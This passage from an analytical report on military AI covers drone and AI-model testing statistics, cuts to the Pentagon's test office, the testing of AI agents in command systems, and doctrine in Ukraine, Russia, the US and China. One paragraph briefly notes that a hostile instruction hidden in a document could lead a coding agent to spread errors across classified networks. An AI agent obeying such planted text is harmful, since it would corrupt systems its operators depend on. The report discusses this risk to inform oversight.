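The coding agents shorten the work by 24 percent in the slow force and 61 percent in the fast one. A force that already gives permission quickly would therefore gain the most, which suggests that coding agents may widen the gap between armies at first. AI will probably speed up the approvals too, by reviewing code for security flaws and drafting agreements, and the table allows for a little of this. But an official still has to accept responsibility for the connection, and faster paperwork doesn't make a company give up rights it profits from.

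AI agents reduce the work of testing less than the work of programming because some tests need real equipment. An agent can simulate two boats exchanging messages, but people still have to test the boats on the water. An agent also needs approval to run on classified networks. Officials may be slow to let one read and change code across many secret systems, since a mistake or a hostile instruction hidden in a document could spread through all of them.

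The missing link in the Minab case, between the 2019 tool and the target database, would probably have been easy to build. A competent engineer could have done it in weeks, and an agent might do it in days. Someone would then have had to decide what happens when the two disagree. If every analyst's note could change the official record, a careless note could remove a real missile launcher from the list, but if no note could, the connection would be pointless. A sensible rule might suspend a strike on any site with an unresolved note until a named officer has reviewed it. Only a commander could impose that rule, though programming it would take an afternoon.

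## Testing and test ranges

An engineer who has written an adapter or retrained a model still does not know whether it will work against an enemy trying to stop it. Within a year or two, an army with enough money can buy most of what it needs to find out, but experienced evaluators and knowledge of the enemy's current jamming take much longer to acquire. Proving that a dangerous error is rare can also take more flights than a program can fly between software updates.

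### What a developer's tests leave out

Developers test to find faults and fix them. They fly a drone themselves, choose the weather and change one thing at a time, so when the drone misses they can usually work out why. Such tests can show that guidance software keeps a truck in view from 500 meters, but not that a tired soldier will lock on to the right truck while someone is jamming the video.

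Operational testing includes tired soldiers and jamming, and Steckler notes that US law requires it for all weapons. These tests are expensive, and because so many things vary at once, evaluators may see a drone miss without learning why. An army that runs only operational tests will struggle to fix the problems it finds.

William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the military needs an independent office to judge whether a system was tested properly. He says program managers and "the people that built it" may not give a straight answer.

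A single successful demonstration is weaker evidence of reliability for an AI model than for an engine, because mechanical parts, unlike models, tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways. The Pentagon rates technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, on which level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

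### What a range needs

| Part | What it adds | Why it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that permit jamming | Shows what a drone does when its radio link or satellite navigation fails | Jamming can disturb airliners and phones, so it takes remote land or sea and the consent of regulators |
| Enemy-like targets | Tests recognition against real shapes, heat, cages and decoys | Captured vehicles are scarce, and the enemy keeps modifying its own |
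| Simulators | Allow thousands of cheap runs, including dangerous ones | Staff have to check them against real flights before anyone can trust the results |
| Instrumentation | Cameras, radio recorders and flight logs help explain a miss | Money buys it quickly, but keeping the data usable takes staff |
| Trained evaluators | Design fair trials and judge the results | They need years of practice, and superiors who accept bad news |

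A test range can reproduce only the jamming its staff know about. The United States could have built an excellent range in 2021 and still tested its drones against much weaker jamming than they faced in Ukraine a year later. A peacetime army therefore depends on intelligence about enemy jammers, or on an ally that faces them every day.

### Three hundred clean flights

Suppose a drone makes n test flights without once attacking the wrong thing. If its true error rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

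(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n test flights produce no errors, testers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate p is below about 3/n. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p. After 300 flights without an error, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. If one error occurs, reaching the same conclusion takes about 475 flights.

Testing in different weather and under different levels of jamming multiplies the work, because testers who want to be sure about each combination need a separate series of flights for it. Four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 12 combinations. The last column below assumes a range that can manage 50 flights a day.

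| Error rate to rule out | Clean flights, one condition | Clean flights, 12 conditions | Days on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 30 | 360 | 7 |
| 5% or more | 60 | 720 | 14 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 3,600 | 72 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 36,000 | 720 |

Testers could avoid most of these flights by assuming that the error rate is the same in all 12 conditions. Then 300 flights would be enough in total, or 25 per condition. But if the assumption is wrong, 25 error-free flights in one condition only rule out error rates above about 11 percent for that condition. A drone can also fail in a combination of conditions that it handles separately. For example, it might navigate by satellite in fog and by camera under jamming, but get lost when there is both fog and jamming.

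A one percent error rate is not a demanding standard for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 drones a day, nearly all flown by pilots. An army that launched that many self-targeting drones could attack the wrong thing 90 times a day and still meet the standard.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred passes over the same parked truck on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Enemies also choose conditions to their advantage. If Russian crews discovered a paint pattern that fooled the software, they would use it widely, and an error that was rare on the range would become common at the front.

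Hit rates are far easier to test than rare errors. The best-known claim in the field, reported by CSIS's interviewees, is that guidance software raises success from about 15 percent to about 75 percent. If that is right, 20 flights with the software and 20 without would almost certainly show a difference, and they would take a day on the range. An independent tester could therefore check the claim at little expense, at least against the jamming in use that month. Measuring a 75 percent hit rate to within five percentage points would take about 290 flights.

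Testing also costs more when the drone is expensive. If every trial destroyed the drone, 3,600 trials would cost $1.8 million with a $500 FPV drone and $360 million with a Switchblade, which Steckler prices at roughly $100,000. Testers can usually reuse a drone by flying it without a warhead, so actual costs are lower. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

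### When the model changes every few weeks

Strictly, a retrained model is a new product, and test results from the previous version do not apply to it. If the model were updated every four weeks, testers would have to make 180 error-free flights every working day to reach 3,600 for each version. At 50 a day, they would reach 1,000 before the next update, or 83 per condition, which is enough to rule out error rates above 3.6 percent in each.

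A model that isn't updated gets worse as the enemy adapts. If approval takes six months, every model is already six months old when it reaches the front.

Engineers can save time by running the old and new models on the same recorded footage. A server can process thousands of clips in hours, and the results reveal targets that the old model recognized and the new one misses. Recorded footage can't show how the drone would have flown, because in real flight each picture depends on how the software steered after the last one. A simulator can partly show this. Testers can then save real flights for conditions in which the two versions behave differently, and give the update to a few crews before the rest.

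American program offices have little official guidance on updating AI models. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace a version back to its data, and what to do as its performance declines. They studied documents, so capable offices may have worked out their own answers, but the findings suggest that two offices could test the same update very differently.

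### Two weeks or seven years

The slowest example is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting. Steckler recounts that the US Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 to meet an urgent request from 2011. The aircraft flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Development continued throughout the six years of assessments, so testing explains only part of the delay. The testing did not prevent accidents in 2020, after which the Navy grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to retire the type.

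Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that front-line failures do not worry the troops: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

That policy makes more sense than it may appear, because Ukraine has moved much of its operational testing to the front. A drone type that makes up 1 percent of the country's flights gets 300 flights in less than four days, under real jamming and with ordinary crews. If someone records the results, few test ranges could match this testing. The drawback is that crews discover the faults under fire. Two weeks also works best for cheap drones with a pilot who can abort an attack. Steckler thinks the reasoning does not apply to fully autonomous weapons, where a failure has worse consequences.

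Limited early testing left the American Switchblade drone unprepared for jamming in Ukraine, yet it made up most of the deliveries under Replicator, a Pentagon program for fielding drones in bulk. Ukrainian units could abandon a bad $500 drone and switch to another. An army that buys a few hundred expensive drones through a formal program can't switch as easily, so it has more to gain from finding faults beforehand.

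Rushing can also waste time. The United States signed a contract for its THAAD missile defense system in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but they failed for years. The manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed hurried development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008.

In 2025 Ukraine's Brave1 launched a service called Test in Ukraine. According to CEPA, it lets foreign developers try out drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to combat and get feedback directly from front-line users. This gives a country at peace access to current jamming and experienced critics, two things it would struggle to provide at home. The service is less useful for preparing for a war over the open Pacific. Readers can learn little from a company's claim that it tested a product in Ukraine unless the company publishes how many drones flew, against what, and how many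 failed.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The army, navy and air force run their own trials, while DOT&E oversees their plans and reports the results to Congress.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut about 74 percent of its staff and almost 80 percent of its budget, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare section, which would probably handle many of the small drones that ground troops use, fell from 19 positions to 4 and then rose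 to 5. GAO also used a figure of 126 authorized positions before the cuts, which would make the drop larger.

The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight dropped from 265 to 173, for several reasons, but staff told GAO that they each had more programs to cover, including some in fields they did not know. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The order also stopped work under a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's test data, and the office had trouble accessing the data for about two months. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. The services still do most of the testing, so the cuts mainly weakened the outside check on it.

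Oversight is thinnest in the "middle tier," a Pentagon buying route that skips many of the usual steps to field prototypes quickly. New technology tends to enter through this route. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to watch it more closely, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. Its staff worry that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

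The public also has less access to test results. DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by July 31 all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to an August letter of complaint from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The law requires an unclassified version, and POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies online. The reports were one of the few public sources on how well American weapons work that did not come from the weapons' makers. Warren and Norcross also noted that Congress had since ordered the Pentagon to fund the office adequately, and that the department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 earlier recommendations on testing.

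### Waivers and the 30-day rule

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth announced that he would treat barriers in areas such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, except those set by law, which include Congress's testing rules. But GAO has asked whether Congress needs to spell out that DOT&E must oversee middle-tier programs, so a fast-moving AI project could have little outside testing without breaking any law.

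The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum on June 5 repeated the one-month target and made assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum named no office to provide this assurance and directed no money to it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

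A 30-day target is less reckless for headquarters software than for a drone, because a language model can answer thousands of test questions overnight, without a test range or suitable weather. Testers still need a set of questions drawn from real military work, with known correct answers, and staff who can judge the mistakes. An office that already had such a set could test a new model in days. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon cleared more suppliers and set tighter deadlines without building the capacity to check the suppliers' models.

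### Testing AI agents in command systems

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing methods are enough to fully meet such a promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

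A review of 240 documented testing practices found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which are less reliable for AI agents. Testers assume, for example, that they can describe in advance what a system will encounter, that its behavior will stay the same over time, that parts which work separately will work together, and that a person can supervise it. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools as it works. If it keeps a memory, each mission changes it slightly, even when nobody has updated it. Several agents can each produce a sensible plan and still interfere with one another.

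The rule of 3/n assumes that trials are independent and that the system does not change between them. Both assumptions may fail for an agent that remembers earlier runs. Long tasks add to the problem because the chance of an error grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself completes a 20-step task without error only 82 percent of the time.

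Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. Testers might show that an agent performs well on one type of mission within set limits, that separate software blocks it from issuing orders, and how much its answers vary when given the same task repeatedly. Some evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field an agent has to stay open to revision. The researchers suggest giving test results an expiry date and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Both measures would also suit a drone model that engineers retrain every few weeks.

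This is a review of methods and interviews, with no original trials of agents. Armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. AI could also do more of the testing, for instance by generating thousands of difficult scenarios for a simulated headquarters. That would help most with decision-support software, since its tests need no airspace or targets.

### Do only careful armies pay for testing?

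A commander might object that testing constrains only the forces that choose to do it. Russia flew self-targeting drones into Zaporizhzhia without having to meet American testing requirements, and a force that waits for 3,600 failure-free flights may face an enemy that skipped such testing. Steckler partly agrees, because fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early when a country is fighting for survival.

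The usual reply is that untested systems fail, as the Switchblade did, or go unused. As an example of disuse, Steckler cites a defense official's account of a US warship captain who put off installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The ship was under threat from missiles and drones, when better software might have been most useful. Better testing might have resolved that uncertainty, although Steckler also blames a lack of doctrine and training. Kane and Chaudhry make the same argument about language models, predicting that operators will bypass any system whose weaknesses nobody has mapped.

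But people do not reliably distrust untested software. Browne and Bailey note that military users have erred both by trusting automation blindly and by rejecting it outright. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike on the school in Minab. Distrust therefore can't replace testing, because crews may reject a good system or trust a bad one.

Whether a military benefits from skipping tests depends largely on who is harmed when the weapon fails. A navy that installs an untested model in its air defenses risks its own ship, and an army whose drones cannot recognize friendly vehicles risks hitting its own soldiers. Both have strong reasons to test whatever their enemies do. A force that sends cheap drones without radios toward an enemy city faces much less pressure. Russia lost one cheap airframe and a small computer in the drone that went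 astray in Zaporizhzhia, and the people it killed were Ukrainian.

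## Doctrine, organization and authority to strike

A drone that has passed every test is of little use until a unit has worked out who should fly it, against which targets, and with whose permission. Doctrine is a force's agreed answer to those questions. Part of it is text that anyone can copy. For example, a Portuguese artillery journal hosts the US Army's field manual on fire support on its website. The rest is what crews and commanders do in practice when they are tired and the radio is failing, and each unit has to learn that for itself.

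*The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade* (Ziller, 2026) describes how far practice can lag behind written doctrine. In Ziller's brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, which deployed for the war with Iran, junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote target coordinates in notebooks and passed them on by voice through several command posts. The Army already had a shortcut, the quick-fire channel, which connects the soldiers who find a target directly to the guns. The brigade introduced it only during its own integration trials, and then found that messages piled up at the receiving end.

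### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The US Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with drones began well. In Iraq in 2006, the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade sent Apaches out with a drone task force called ODIN to hunt people planting roadside bombs. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, told Steckler that teaming raised the success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, counting a mission as a success if it killed the enemy without American casualties. This is a commander's recollection of fighting insurgents, so it is weak evidence for how teaming would work against an army with jammers and air defenses. But the soldiers kept changing their methods, and even fitted drones with radio relays for areas that ground towers could not reach.

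In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and Shadow reconnaissance drones under one command. It was retiring its scout helicopter, and the Shadow was familiar and cheaper than an armed drone. *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) gives three reasons the program failed.

The Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, dismissed calls for more drones, saying too many would "start taking away from manned platforms."

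The Army also underestimated how hard it would be to make the two kinds of platoon work together. Officers with flight training led the helicopter platoons, while the warrant officers in charge of drone platoons did not need experience operating drones. The two groups trained far apart, in Alabama and Arizona. The squadrons practiced flying undetected from rough sites, but the Shadow drone needed a runway and sounded like a lawnmower.

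Finally, units had no good way to report that the idea was not working. When mid-ranking officers questioned it, their superiors blamed poor leadership or a lack of effort. The Army promoted people who persisted and reported success. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, largely for its work with the Shadow. The squadron had qualified Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of gunnery, but only in training conditions arranged to suit the drone. In 2024 the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing, months after announcing its end.

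Steckler served in the program and is the main source for this account, so other participants might tell it differently. The Shadow was also an aging aircraft, and a better drone might have saved part of the plan. But Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset" and aviation units "just a liability." Since the aircraft was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that organization mattered.

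The most expensive failure was taking too long to stop the program, which used hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of working hours over about eleven years, although its limits were clear early on. It was meant to fill the gap left by the scout helicopter, and ending it left another gap. In AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*, an Army official who studies drone warfare admits that soldiers currently have little drone capability.

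### Drone forces in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's army changed much faster, although its leaders were also slow to see the value of new drones. Euromaidan Press (2024) traces FPV strikes to July 2022, when a soldier in the 93rd Brigade, wanting to show visiting Swiss military correspondents some action, attached a munition to a racing drone and flew it through the door of a hut with Russian soldiers inside. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that people at the highest levels at first resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. Demand from the front eventually overrode these doubts.

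By early 2023, Ukrainian brigades were forming their own drone units, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. That summer, Russia used FPV drones against Ukraine's offensive (CNAS, a Washington think tank). In June 2024, Ukraine appointed a commander for a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Russia established its own in November 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2025).

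A separate branch can give drone crews their own commanders, budget and doctrine. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military, Ukraine's branch makes up 3 percent of the armed forces and has destroyed nearly $40 billion worth of Russian targets. Those figures overstate the effect of creating the branch, because it took many of its best pilots and teams from ordinary brigades, where they would have hit some of the same targets.

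Russia's best-known drone organization, the Rubicon center, is older than the country's drone branch. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) explains that Defense Minister Andrei Belousov founded it in August 2024 because the Russian military had not evenly shared useful innovations from earlier volunteer-funded projects. Rubicon combines research, purchasing, training and combat. Its detachments get drones straight from the manufacturers and report back on how they perform. They mostly hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles well behind the front, and they teach new tactics to crews from regular units.

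Rubicon helped Russia retake the Ukrainian-held part of its Kursk region within about eight months of the center's founding. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka attributed some later Russian advances to Rubicon, because they could no longer supply their forward positions. These assessments are more credible than Russian praise would be because they come from an enemy. However, Rubicon did not produce a breakthrough.

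Rubicon's growth has been harder to manage. It grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, lowered its standards, and took drone crews from regiments that needed them. When its commander moved to another drone brigade, about 600 people went too.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* warned that centralization could slow Russian innovation. Rubicon's early record is evidence against that forecast, at least for a well-funded elite unit, but the forecast may still hold for the rest of the army. In The War Zone's *Russia Creates New Military Branch Dedicated To Drone Warfare*, an analyst said in late 2025 that the Russian military had no official standards for many uses of tactical drones and that some units sent pilots into assaults as ordinary infantry. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence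 Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* says that one purpose of the new branch is to standardize tactics and expects the branch to have about 190 battalions.

Russia's "Drone Line" shows that an army can copy the name of another army's program without copying its organization. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) explains that Ukraine had used the name for five drone regiments and brigades, which were meant to extend the zone in which drones could attack 10 to 15 kilometers beyond the Russian front line. In summer 2025 Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army gave the name to a way of dividing work among the crews it already had.

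The army split 32 kilometers of front into 18 sectors in two bands. Crews in the first band attacked everything up to 5 kilometers past the front line. A second group of 293 people, with 560 drones a day, attacked supply routes from 5 to 10 kilometers out, and Rubicon attacked targets beyond that. Within months the larger formation above this army adopted the scheme with 60 sectors, which it later cut to 54. Another Russian army tried bands reaching 5, 25 and 35 kilometers. The Russians could copy the idea from Ukraine, but they had to work out the distances and the division of labor by trial and error.

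### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine can also change what its units do without rewriting a manual. Under its Army of Drones Bonus program, units earn points by submitting video of their strikes, which specialists at Brave1 check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two pieces of visual evidence. Units spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online market. In its first year they ordered $1 billion worth.

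*Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes how the country's defense ministry steers its units by changing what it rewards. In September 2025, when Russia was relying more on small infantry assault groups, the ministry doubled the points for hitting Russian soldiers. Since April 2026, hitting a drone operator has earned twice as many points as hitting an infantryman. On December 4, the ministry announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones. Another rule gives extra rewards for new ways of using unmanned systems, so that good tactics spread.

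This works as a kind of doctrine that the ministry can revise in a day. It sets priorities from the center but lets commanders choose their equipment. Ziller's American brigade had much less freedom. It spent about 3,500 hours trying to connect its sensors and weapons, but the resulting system was only partly digital and still too slow for combat. Ziller wants the Army to let brigade commanders buy equipment themselves and division commanders approve the integration work.

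The points system has its own distortions. It rewards what a camera can record, and it initially covered only drone strikes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence later had to add rewards for reconnaissance, sniper fire and other air defense work, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. Units in sectors full of targets also earn more drones than equally skilled units in quiet sectors.

The totals are a poor measure of how well the system works. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October. A hit means the drone reached its target, whether or not it destroyed it. If only 15 percent of drones succeeded, as CSIS's interviewees estimated for ordinary FPV drones, Ukraine would have needed about 1.7 million drones in October, but Steckler puts its production in the hundreds of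 thousands a month. Success rates have probably risen, reusable bombers probably account for many hits, and the count may be generous. More units may also be reporting their strikes because they are now rewarded for it.

### Permission to fire

A trained crew that has found a target and has the right drone ready may still have to wait for permission to strike. Rules of engagement are a force's own instructions on when its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law of armed conflict. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, which is long enough for a moving vehicle to get away. The same military gave clearance in both wars, so the difference probably reflects policy much more than technology.

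Slow clearance to strike limits how much AI can speed up an attack. If software cuts the time needed to find a target and choose a weapon from 20 minutes to two, and clearance takes five minutes, the whole process shrinks from 25 minutes to seven, a saving of 72 percent. If clearance takes an hour, the process shrinks from 80 minutes to 62, a saving of 22.5 percent.

The wait can be useful, because someone may be checking for civilians or friendly troops. Military lawyers also advise commanders on planned targets. Separately, they review new weapons before a force fields them, to see whether they have any lawful use. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews of the states that joined it. The United States did not join, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. It is unclear how much engineers can change a drone's AI model before the drone needs another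 review.

A government can loosen its rules on strike authority overnight, unlike most other limits on military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has complained of "overbearing rules of engagement," and his department can rewrite them. The danger is that a force will save time by dropping the checks, as apparently happened before the Minab school strike. Delegating the decision safely takes longer, because senior commanders have to trust junior ones and give them enough information to judge a target.

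Drones have moved the decision to strike to lower levels of command in Ukraine. OSW reports that the chain of command has become drastically shorter because units in the combat zone fly the drones themselves. A Russian drone that picks its own target needs no clearance in flight, but someone has already authorized it to strike a type of target in a given area, without knowing which particular object it would find.

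American policy on autonomous weapons lets commanders judge how much human control is appropriate. Steckler notes that the US military has no rules of engagement written for such systems, and that self-defense is especially awkward. A helicopter crew under attack may fire back without the usual clearance, but it is unclear whether a drone with nobody aboard can act in self-defense. A force that decided it could would create a large loophole in its rules.

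### Is doctrine the hardest part?

The Apache case fits Horowitz's theory that the need for organizational change can delay even a rich army. So does the Pentagon's Replicator program, which Steckler says gave units new weapons without guidance on how to use them. Ukraine and Russia seem to be counterexamples.

| Change | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone units in Ukrainian brigades | First FPV strike, July 2022 | Early 2023 | About 6 months |
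| Russian use of FPV drones in a major battle | Ukraine's first FPV strike, July 2022 | Summer 2023 | About 1 year |
| Separate Ukrainian drone branch | First FPV strike, July 2022 | Commander appointed, June 2024 | About 2 years |
| Rubicon's first major success | Founded August 2024 | Kursk, by April 2025 | About 8 months |
| End of the Apache–Shadow pairing | Began 2014 | 2025 | About 11 years |

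Two years is quick for setting up a new branch of the armed forces. Most armies take longer than that to design and buy a new aircraft, so doctrine was not the slowest part of the capability in Ukraine.

Small-unit tactics changed fastest, while both armies still argue about who commands drone units at different distances from the front. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces can support ground troops but usually do not answer to the corps commander responsible for that stretch of front, which causes friction. Trying out a new chain of command is harder than trying out a new tactic, which a soldier can do in an afternoon, because it takes people, money and authority away from someone.

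War also gives armies feedback that they lack in peacetime. If a Ukrainian tactic fails, the crew finds out the same day and has good reason to abandon it. The Apache squadrons received an award instead. Doctrine is therefore probably the hardest part of military AI for a peacetime army to acquire, more because such an army can ignore its failures than because people learn slowly. Money does not fix this, and stealing another army's manuals would not help much. Exercises against an opponent who is free to jam, hide and cheat would help, provided officers are not penalized for reporting bad results.

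### China

China is the most important case of a large military without recent war experience. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Chinese military writers have been frank about the effect on its officers. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) cites their criticism of the "five incapables" of some commanders, who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Officers need these skills to use AI well, since software that ranks targets in seconds helps little if the officer is afraid to choose one.

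*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The experts who wrote them worried about testing, vulnerable networks, collecting and managing military data, and whether anyone could trust AI in combat. Americans complain of nearly the same problems, which suggests that the problems come with the technology. The articles may overstate the difficulties, since researchers who want funding have reason to stress unsolved problems. Even the newest articles are also several years old.

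In April 2024 China abolished its Strategic Support Force, less than nine years after creating it to handle space, cyber and electronic warfare, and set up a separate force to run military information networks. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it showed large uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and robot dogs. China can clearly reorganize by decree and build the machines. Steckler cites a report that Chinese soldiers are also training for "counter-AI warfare," which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, one of the military's highest-ranking generals, and eight other senior officers. Such purges might remove obstacles to reform or teach the remaining officers to avoid risks.

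This evidence does not show what a Chinese company commander does when the drone video cuts out. Outsiders studying China mostly have parades, organization charts and published articles, whereas in Ukraine they can examine wrecks, watch strike footage and interview soldiers on one side about the other. An analyst who had only the US Army's official papers in 2024 would have thought the Apache–Shadow pairing was going well. Recent combat experience does not make an army easy to assess either. Russia had been fighting in Syria since 2015, yet many Western analysts expected it to take Kyiv within days in 2022.

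Estimates of China's ability to use military AI should therefore have a wide margin of error in both directions. Accounts of Chinese exercises in which a unit failed and then changed its methods would narrow that margin more than another parade would, and the Chinese military press sometimes reports failures.

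## Operators, engineers and commanders

An army can create a drone branch by decree, but the people it needs take very different lengths of time to train. Besides pilots, it needs technicians to repair the drones, engineers to work out why a software update made them miss, and commanders to decide where to send them. The pilot's training time in the table reflects Ukrainian practice, and the other times are rough estimates.

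| Role | Work | Time to become competent |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone, finds the target, decides when to lock on | 3 to 4 months from civilian life |
| Technician | Repairs drones, swaps radios and cameras, loads new software | Weeks, for someone who knows electronics |
| Software engineer near the front | Finds out why a drone failed and corrects the code | Months, for an experienced programmer |
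| Planner | Chooses routes, timing and the number of drones | About a year |
| Evaluator | Designs fair trials and judges the results | Several years |
| Commander | Knows what to ask of a system and when to leave it on the ground | Ten years or more |

Money helps most with technicians and programmers, whom an army can hire from civilian companies. It has to train its own commanders.

Planning a drone mission can take more work than flying it. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he does not know. Long-range routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which help the drone evade Russian air defenses.

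### How Ukraine trains a drone pilot

Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, describe how Ukraine trains drone pilots, based on interviews they held there in 2025. A recruit first does 51 days of basic military training. Future pilots then spend about five weeks at a drone center, where they learn to fly several types. Their own unit trains them further, for three to four weeks in the case of the Azov Corps, which brings the total to about 107 to 114 days. New pilots then shadow an experienced crew at the front. The person in charge of that stage in one unit considers it the most important.

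By spring 2026 most new pilots went to a flight school first, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. But some recruits have already taken a civilian course, and some soldiers still learn by spending time with their unit's drone section.

It is hard to say how many pilots Ukraine trains. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025* gives the official count as more than 5,000 operators in 2025 through private and state schools. Three large Ukrainian charities told Matlack and Gill that they had trained more than 250,000 people since 2022. The ministry probably counts only people who went through its certification scheme. The charities' total includes courses in engineering, navigation and mission planning, and may count a soldier once for each course taken. Manufacturers also teach soldiers to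 use their own products. Militarnyi's *More Than 500 Soldiers Trained to Operate Sokil UAVs* (2026) describes one such program, for one model of reconnaissance drone.

Many of the people Matlack and Gill interviewed estimated that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Some of them sell drones or teach pilots, and nobody explained how to measure that share. CSIS's interviews allow a rough check. If an ordinary pilot succeeds in 12.5 percent of missions and an expert in 40 percent, then 69 percent of the expert's successes come from being better than an ordinary pilot ((40 − 12.5) ÷ 40). This result makes the estimate believable for drones without guidance software.

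Ukraine also needs instructors, and many of the best candidates would otherwise be flying missions. It opened a school for instructors in May 2025, according to UkrMilitary's *Syrskyi Announces UAV Unit Expansion and Instructor School Launch* (2025). Some charities can keep their instructors out of the draft by training an agreed number of soldiers. At one army center, instructors spend two or three days a month practicing with experienced operators, because otherwise their lessons would soon be out of date.

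### Keeping 40,000 operators

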